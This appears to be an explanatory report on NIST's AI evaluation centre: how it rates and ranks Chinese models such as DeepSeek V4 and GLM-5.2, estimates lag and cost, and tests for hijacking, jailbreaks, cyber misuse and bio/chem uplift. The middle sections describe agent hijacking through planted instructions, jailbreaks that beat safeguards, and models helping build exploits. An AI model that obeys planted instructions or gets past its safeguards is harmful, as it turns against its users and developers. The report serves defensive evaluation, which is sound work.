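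The same lead looks smaller on very easy tasks. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time, but if V4 solves it only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. The mathematics benchmarks, where every model in the table scored at least 90%, are therefore a poor measure of how far apart the models are.

When the Center fitted the model, it gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise a benchmark with hundreds of questions would have outweighed one with 30. But the rule also gives half the total weight to three of the nine benchmarks in the table: ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning benchmark and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only cyber benchmark, while three mathematics tests share one domain.

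Those are the three benchmarks that Brand and Lambert blamed for V4's low rating. They pointed out that one result was partly extrapolated, one benchmark was private, and the Center had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The comparison with Opus 4.6 supports their point about how much these benchmarks affected the rating. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Its overall rating was still 199 points lower, which gives Opus 4.6 about three times V4's odds of solving a typical task.

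No choice of weights is neutral. Someone worried about hacking might want cyber to count for more than a fifth, while someone buying a model for homework help might not want it to count at all.

### Can one scale hold every skill?

The formula gives each model a single θ for hacking, chemistry and mathematics alike. If that were exactly right, GPT-5.5's odds of success would be about 14 times V4's on every task. But the raw scores give a ratio of about 5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%, and about 1.3 on FrontierScience, where they scored 79% and 74%.

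Some of the shortfall is expected, because a benchmark usually contains tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither solves, and these bring the overall scores closer together. Faulty questions that no model can get right would have a similar effect. Still, this seems unlikely to explain all of the difference between hacking and science. V4 probably has uneven skills, and a score of 800 averages over them.

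A good argument for using one scale anyway is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension of general capability dominated results across the 39 benchmarks in Epoch's index. "Claudiness" refers to a second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out. The index uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also places models and benchmarks on one scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is more complex and gives each model four abilities instead of one. A single number is therefore a reasonable summary of general progress, but a poor guide to how well a particular model does a particular kind of work.

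The Center's formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination a, so that p = σ(a(θ − δ)). When a is high, the chance of success rises sharply once a model is good enough, but when a is low, success depends more on luck or on something other than ability.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler assumption on eight benchmarks and up to 192 models, and rejected it every time. Within each benchmark, discrimination varied about tenfold between questions. The benchmarks measured refusals and truthfulness, so the result may not hold for tests of capability. But it suggests that the Center should show how much its rankings would change under the richer formula.

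However, the richer formula needs more data. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while the Center had 35 models. Even with their larger sample, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add statistical constraints to keep their estimates stable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that some widely used fitting tools could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. The Center said it chose the one-parameter version because it was simple and predicted well. That seems sensible with so few models, but the ±28-point interval around V4's score probably doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the formula is right.

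It is also unclear how the formula applies to PortBench. As the Center describes it, the formula covers tasks that a model either solves or fails, while PortBench gives partial credit.

### From a score to "about 8 months"

To convert points into months, the Center plots each model's ability against its release date. It then fits a straight line through the frontier models, defined as those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart from a Chinese model back to the time when American models had reached the same level. V4's ability was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

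The number of months depends on how fast American models were improving. If they went from about 800 points to 1260 in eight months, they gained nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4's confidence interval of ±28 points equals about half a month in either direction.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes GPT-5's scores on four benchmarks that the Center later used for V4. V4 did better on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% against 92% on SMT. The Center may have changed its setup between the two reports, so these comparisons are rough. But V4 could match GPT-5 overall only if it did worse on other tests.

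By the Center's reading, however, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out only about two months earlier. Developers choose which results to publish and have an interest in choosing flattering ones. DeepSeek's report did not include the benchmarks on which V4 did worst in the Center's tests.

CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own paper as conceding that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". It compares V4's reasoning and agent skills to those of models about half a year old. The Center's estimate of eight months is therefore closer to DeepSeek's own estimate than the two-month figure suggests.

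Outside estimates vary as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does almost the same calculation with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The earliest closed model with the same score as V4 was Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which gives a gap of 2.2 months. According to Brand and Lambert, the gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index has mostly stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

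The UK government has also tested V4, but only on cyber skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI then gave V4 a much longer task, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new. So a model's lag behind the frontier can vary with task length, even within one domain. UK AISI put less weight on the longer task because it had fewer tests of that kind.

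These groups also disagree about the trend. The Center's chart shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared the chart with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a fairly steady gap, and suggested that the Center probably has a political agenda. The UK institute found that the leading open-weight models had narrowed their lag in cyber skills from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

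The Center's weights and its choice of hard, partly private tests could produce its result without any political motive. Those tests may even be the better measure, since easy public benchmarks can hide a real gap. Brand and Lambert both consider the benchmarks imperfect, but they could not agree on how far the best open models trail the closed ones. Brand thinks the gap is smaller than Lambert does. "About 8 months" is best read as V4's lag on the Center's suite. The claim that V4 trailed the American frontier is much safer, since all these estimates support it.

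### What the answers cost

A weaker model can be the better purchase if it is cheap enough, so the Center also compared costs. It looked for American models that did not perform significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks and did not cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini met both conditions.

Prices per token are a poor guide to what a task will cost, because one model may write far more than another before it reaches an answer. The two developers also charge differently for input and output. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI charged $4.50. DeepSeek charged more per million tokens of new input, at $1.74 compared with $0.75, but less for input stored from an earlier step, at about 1.5 cents compared with 7.5 cents. The lower price for stored input favors V4 on long tasks with a lot of rereading.

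The Center therefore worked out the full cost of each task that both models solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The Center left out ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run failed, and PortBench because the Center's cost method could not yet handle partial credit.

Because the Center used only one reference model, its finding shows only that V4 was somewhat cheaper than one small American model of similar overall ability. The UK institute compared V4 with Opus 4.5, the older closed model that matched it on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28. The Center had ruled out expensive models like Opus 4.5 before it started. That makes sense for testing whether a buyer could find an American model as cheap as V4, but the comparison doesn't show how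 much buyers of the larger American models could save by switching.

Counting only the tasks that both models solved also ignores the money spent on failed attempts, which a customer would still have to pay for.

### The first report, on DeepSeek's 2025 models

The V4 evaluation belongs to a series that began in September 2025 with *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which covered security and censorship as well as ability. In software engineering and cyber, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

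The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 varied by benchmark. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89.0%. DeepSeek's models were also improving quickly. R1, an earlier model, had solved only 16.7% of Cybench, and V3.1 raised the share of SWE-Bench Verified solved from R1's 25.4% to 54.8%.

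The Center found at that time that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, the opposite of its May 2026 conclusion about cost. Both findings could well be right, since they concern different models at different prices. Each rests on a single American model.

The Center tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1.

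### GLM-5.2

According to *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release, and published the assessment on July 17. The Center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cyber as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The Center also tested the model's safeguards, with mixed results.

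The table compares GLM-5.2 with V4 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos Preview. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, was new to the suite. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
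|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | no result | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
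| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

The American models ran without their developers' usual filters in these tests. The table therefore shows the gap in what the models can do, and ordinary customers may not be able to use all of the capability measured in the American models.

As with DeepSeek, the Center rated GLM-5.2 lower than its developer did. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Center agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

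The table gives little support for the idea that China caught up by two months between April and June, even though the estimated lag fell from eight months to six. On most of the eight benchmarks used to test both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within two points of each other, and the largest difference involves V4's hacking score, which was estimated. Yet the Center matched V4 to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months apart.

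Changes to the suite may explain part of this. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no abstract reasoning domain, so it leaves out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. Committing to a suite in advance protects an evaluation from selective reporting, but it doesn't make results comparable across evaluations if the suite changes.

The evidence for GLM-5.2 is stronger on cyber, where the Center fitted a separate ability scale. The UK institute, using different tasks and larger token limits, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far on the long simulated attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

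Later in July the two institutes published a shorter joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), of a newer Moonshot model. They ran only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, which it had not yet released as open-weight. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in the Center's own assessment two weeks earlier. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

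Comparisons like these go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models. By then Z.ai had also replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

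## How NIST tests resistance to hijacking and misuse

Besides measuring how well a model completes a task under fixed conditions, the Center tests what people can make a model do against the wishes of its user or developer. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out instead of the user's request. In misuse, the user is the attacker and asks for help that the model's safeguards should block.

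In both kinds of test, the tester plays the attacker, so the result depends on the tester's effort. One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but a failed attempt proves much less because someone with more skill or patience might still succeed. A hijacking rate of zero therefore means little without a description of the attacks the testers tried.

### How effort changes the result

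Agents are vulnerable to hijacking because a model usually receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates the user's instructions from ones an attacker planted.

In January 2025, the Center's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described experiments on agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich. In earlier AgentDojo tests, this model had been among the best at resisting hijacking. Each AgentDojo scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

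The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from the Center and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

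Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate on a set of five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. Since the average was only 80%, some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked easily. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, and the average doesn't show which of these a hijacker could achieve.

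The security company Gray Swan involved many more people in testing by holding a public competition. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and they hijacked every model at least once, according to the Center's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Staff from the Center worked on that paper with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies.

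Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who planted instructions in 1,000 emails could expect about five to work. A real attacker's success rate could be higher, because the competition's rates include all the participants' failed experiments, and an attacker would reuse whatever had worked.

Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A collection of old attacks is therefore a poor test of a strong model, though it can reveal that a model is weak.

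### The hijacking test

The Center's current test, HijackEval, is private. The model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, in which the Center plants an attacker's instructions. The Center then records whether the agent partly or fully completes the attacker's task.

The Center first uses attacks that anyone can find online. It tries them on a practice set of scenarios, picks the one that works best against the model for each malicious task and type of document, and measures the success rate on a separate set. Choosing attacks this way imitates an attacker who prepares in advance. Using a separate set reduces the effect of luck, since one of several dozen attacks will probably look good by chance on the scenarios used to choose it.

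Next, a program searches for attacks tailored to the model, testing one candidate after another. The Center plots the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidates tested. The curve shows how much searching it takes to hijack the model, which is more informative than a single rate. However, the search in the latest published round covered only one malicious task and one type of document.

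### The cyber safeguard tests

To test safeguards against misuse, the Center asks the model for help with hacking and clearly states a malicious or unauthorized purpose in each request. Many cyber tasks are dual-use, so without a stated purpose, refusing would not always be right. For example, a company's own security staff might ask how to exploit a flaw.

The Center sends each request first without a jailbreak and then with the public jailbreak that works best on that model. It doesn't describe using a separate set of requests to choose the jailbreak, so the compliance rates with a jailbreak may be slightly too high. Other AI models grade whether each response fully complies with the request and how much relevant detail it contains. The second measure is needed because a jailbreak can produce an answer with nothing useful in it.

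Another test uses tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark based on flaws in the Chrome browser. The model acts as an agent and tries to build a working attack in response to a request with no openly malicious wording. The Center counts how many messages the model completes before it refuses or a filter stops it.

For all these tests, the Center ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, although it had turned those filters off to measure capability. It ran the Chinese open-weight models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would. The comparison is realistic for users, but it doesn't show whether the American models would be harder to misuse than the Chinese ones without their filters. It also doesn't cover the Chinese developers' own apps, which may have filters.

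### What the tests found in GLM-5.2

The Center's assessment of GLM-5.2, from July 2026, is the fullest recent account of these tests. The table gives the size of each one.

| Test | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public hijacking attacks | Best of 31 attacks, for 4 malicious tasks and 3 types of document | Never hijacked |
| Automated search for hijacking attacks | 1 malicious task and 1 type of document, 5 runs | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than American closed models |
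| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, sent plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks, up to 300 messages each | No refusals |

GLM-5.2's safeguards apparently depend more on how a request is worded than on the task itself. The model usually refused requests with an explicitly malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, but it never refused to build an exploit. This is a serious weakness because attackers don't need to state their purpose.

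Ten tasks are a small sample. Suppose that GLM-5.2 refuses a share r of all such tasks. The probability of seeing no refusals in 10 independent tasks is then

(1 − r)^10

If a model refuses none of 10 tasks, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%, the one-sided 95% upper bound given by 1 − 0.05^(1/10). The Center would need 59 tasks in a row without a refusal to bring that bound down to 5%.

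The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and typical. All 10 concern the same component of one browser, so they may not show how GLM-5.2 responds to other kinds of hacking.

Still, the Center's conclusion that the safeguards allow exploit development doesn't require a precise compliance rate. A model that refused a quarter of these tasks would still help with the rest, and an attacker could try again after a refusal. A small sample is a bigger problem for a claim that safeguards work. Even if a model refused all 30 malicious cyber requests, its true compliance rate for such requests could be nearly 10%.

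No similar calculation is possible for the hijacking result, because the Center doesn't say how many scenarios it used. The Center called GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The model did less well on biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did.

All of these results come from prompting the model. Anyone with a model's weights can also alter the model so that it stops refusing, and the Center did not test altered versions, so it treats its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

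Newer Chinese models have shown the same weakness in exploit development. In joint tests of Kimi K3, the Center and the UK institute found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. The Center published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17, 2026. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

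Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how that comparison turns out. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### The DeepSeek findings of 2025

The Center's September 2025 report had found much weaker defenses in DeepSeek's models. According to the Center's summary, agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

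Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one of the underlying rates behind the 12-fold ratio, which alone doesn't show how common hijacking was. DeepSeek's V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and the leading American model sent none.

The gap on jailbreaks was just as wide. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to 95–100% of harmful requests, and the American models to 5–12%. As with the GLM-5.2 results, these figures don't reflect any filters in the developer's own app.

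Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even with a jailbreak. The two reports may not have used the same requests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But it seems a Chinese developer can release an open-weight model that resists public jailbreaks fairly well, at least until someone alters the weights.

### The censorship measure

For the 2025 report, the Center also tested models for political censorship, a test that needs no attacker. It asked them questions on political subjects (190, according to Daily Security Review) and checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

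In December 2025, the Center published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that used a larger set of questions. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer to a question agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. Censorship was also low in Spanish and Arabic.

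To score an answer, someone must decide which statements are party talking points and whether the answer agrees with them. That requires more judgment than checking whether an agent sent an email. The Center also belongs to a government with an interest in the result.

The Center has since left the measure out of its main reports on Chinese models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. Its GLM-5.2 report covered hijacking and safeguards again but included no censorship results and did not explain why. Representative Ro Khanna questioned the omission in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). NIST's list of the Center's duties still includes assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. Readers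 therefore cannot tell from these reports whether DeepSeek's models became more or less censored between V3.1 and V4.

### Faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

NIST's work with American developers aims instead to find faults so that the developers can fix them. The details of the 2025 work come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic released on September 12 of that year, and the companies chose what to disclose.

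The Center tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can act for users on websites where they have logged in. Early access helped the Center's staff learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

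At first the Center's team thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, the team found a way to combine them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the defenses, and the institute attacked again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain parts of its filters.

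The work with Anthropic lasted about a year and involved both governments' testers. They examined several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found various ways to get harmful requests or answers past the filters, both before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes patches for some of the faults. One jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

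In both cases the testers had help that a criminal would lack. Anthropic supplied versions of its models with different levels of protection, internal documents, and the scores its filters gave each attempt. OpenAI let the UK institute read the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access saves time, but an outsider would have much more trouble finding some of the faults it reveals. Toward the end of the OpenAI work, the UK institute could not develop a jailbreak that beat the whole system without setting off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

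Neither company published success rates from before and after the fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the products became. OpenAI does report that the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger afterward. OpenAI could also repair ChatGPT Agent for every user at once. This is not possible with open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

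### Why the work takes weeks and has to be repeated

The ChatGPT Agent attack required people who understood both ordinary software security and how models can be misled, and an expert in only one of these fields might have missed it. Testers also need time to learn a particular system. Anthropic said that sustained work uncovered more complex faults than single evaluations could, and that it was in daily contact with the testers during critical periods. OpenAI said that testing in three other campaigns on its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

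Even preparing the tests takes skilled labor. Before its AgentDojo experiments, the Center's technical staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding malicious tasks, such as stealing a database.

Much of this work goes out of date when a developer releases a new model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, and a tester who had reused them would have missed the attack that worked 81% of the time. Developers also change their filters between models, which can fix old weaknesses or create new ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about a month after the Center published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the earlier results could not show whether the new model's safeguards were better or worse.

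Automation can do part of the search. The government testers who worked with Anthropic built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked broadly, and the Center used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. People still have to choose which harms to test, give the search a starting point and check whether an apparent success would do real damage.

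## How NIST tests for help with biological and chemical weapons

The Center can test a model's hacking skills by letting the model attack real software on an isolated machine and seeing whether the attack works. Its tests for help with biological and chemical weapons have to stop well short of making a weapon, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much a model would help an attacker.

Checking whether a model answers sensitive questions is fairly quick. Checking whether its answers are correct takes more work, and finding out whether AI helps people do better at real tasks takes far more.

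| What testers measure | What they need | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model answers sensitive questions | Experts to choose the questions and decide what a detailed answer would contain | Whether the answers are correct |
| Whether the answers are correct | Experts to write and check an answer key | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Whether people with AI help do better | Participants, a control group and supervisors, plus a laboratory if the tasks are physical | Whether the result holds for a real weapon, or for newer models |

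Security clearances matter mainly when the test material is secret. For example, an answer key for questions about weapons could be more dangerous than anything the model writes, so only cleared staff could prepare it or grade answers against it. Secret material is even harder to use in a trial with human participants, because the participants would learn it.

### Whether a model answers

The biology test in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* is the cheapest kind to run. The Center wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and measured how often each model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. To measure detail, it used a separate grading guide for each question and calculated the percentage of relevant keywords that appeared in the response.

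GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share of the questions than the other Chinese models, but a much larger share than the American models, and its answers were more detailed than theirs. It answered more often than the American models with or without a public jailbreak, although jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

As in the cyber safeguard tests, only the American models ran with filters, including any their developers designed for particular subjects. These filters may account for much of the gap.

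Counting keywords also can't catch errors. If a good answer would contain ten keywords, a response with nine of them scores 90% for detail even if it puts every step in the wrong order. A model that gives fluent but wrong instructions will therefore look more dangerous than it is, and one that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. The test is a reasonable check on safeguards, which should stop the model from answering at all, but it can't measure GLM-5.2's knowledge of biology.

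### Whether the answers are correct

The Center has published some evidence on accuracy. In its 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it compared the model's answers to multiple-choice biology questions with human experts' answers. Its later reports on Chinese models include general science benchmarks, but these don't focus on knowledge useful for weapons.

Other testers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the chemistry part. GLM-5.2 scored 77.5%, its successor GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. The lowest score reported was 58.6%.

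These scores look higher than they should because guessing at random would get 25% of the questions right. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/4

Solving for k gives about 70% for GLM-5.2 and 50% for Beam. The correction is rough because a model that can rule out one or two of the options will guess better than chance. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can recognize correct answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that higher accuracy doesn't show that a model can help make chemical weapons in practice.

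Benchmarks like this also become less useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, which the Center uses for its rankings, to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer provided useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real-world risks. The average score could therefore rise only slightly while the most worrying abilities improved a lot.

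### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, covers more than the Center's own biology test. It is the first benchmark from a cooperative research agreement that Scale and the Center signed in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

The DualChem benchmark has 600 ambiguous chemistry questions, whereas many safety tests use openly harmful requests. The same question could come from a graduate student with a failed experiment or from someone who intends harm. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Chemistry experts wrote them, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026). Experts from the Center and elsewhere in the government helped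 decide what the benchmark should cover and how to classify the questions. Scale has kept the data private.

Besides the models' accuracy, which averaged about 50%, Scale looked at three other things:

- **Refusals.** Models often recognized that a question had a possible harmful use, but answered most of these questions anyway. Whether a model noticed the risk had little to do with whether it refused.
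- **Judgments of severity.** When Scale asked models to rate how serious a scenario was, their ratings matched those of human experts only weakly.
- **Help to people.** Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it.

The first result is a problem for developers who rely on refusals. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Refusing every ambiguous question would be a poor solution, because it would make a model useless to ordinary chemists.

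With AI help, the human participants' share of correct answers rose 16 percentage points, from 32% to 48%, which roughly doubled their odds of answering correctly. Sehwag described the aim as measuring how much help a novice could get, but someone with a chemistry degree isn't a novice, and may gain less from basic explanations and more from advanced ones. The participants were also answering questions, so the result doesn't show whether they could have done the work in a laboratory.

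The agreement let the Center use Scale's capacity to build tests, and let Scale draw on the government's knowledge of the risks. But DualChem was published about 20 months after the agreement was signed, and it covers only one field. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in doing so, and it also builds tests for private companies. Fenkell said interpreting the results and setting policy should remain the government's job.

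### Uplift studies and NIST's draft guide

On November 24, 2026, the Center published a draft guide to measuring uplift from AI, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). NIST is accepting comments on it until February 22, 2027. The guide follows a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, in which NIST warned that such benchmarks work less well when people are part of what a tester wants to evaluate, according to *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026).

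Uplift studies borrow their basic design from medical trials. Researchers assign participants at random to one group that can use AI and another that can't, then give both groups the same tasks. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ is the rate without it, uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁/p₀

The percentage-point increase and the ratio can give very different impressions when success is rare. An increase from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points, but it triples the number of people who succeed. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the ratio may matter more.

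The control group usually has internet access, since a real attacker would too. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly says that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure the risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has, an approach CSIS compares to NIST's guidelines on misuse. If the control group had no internet access, almost any model would look dangerous. But search engines now put AI answers at the top of their results, so researchers have to block these answers or accept that the control group is getting some AI help.

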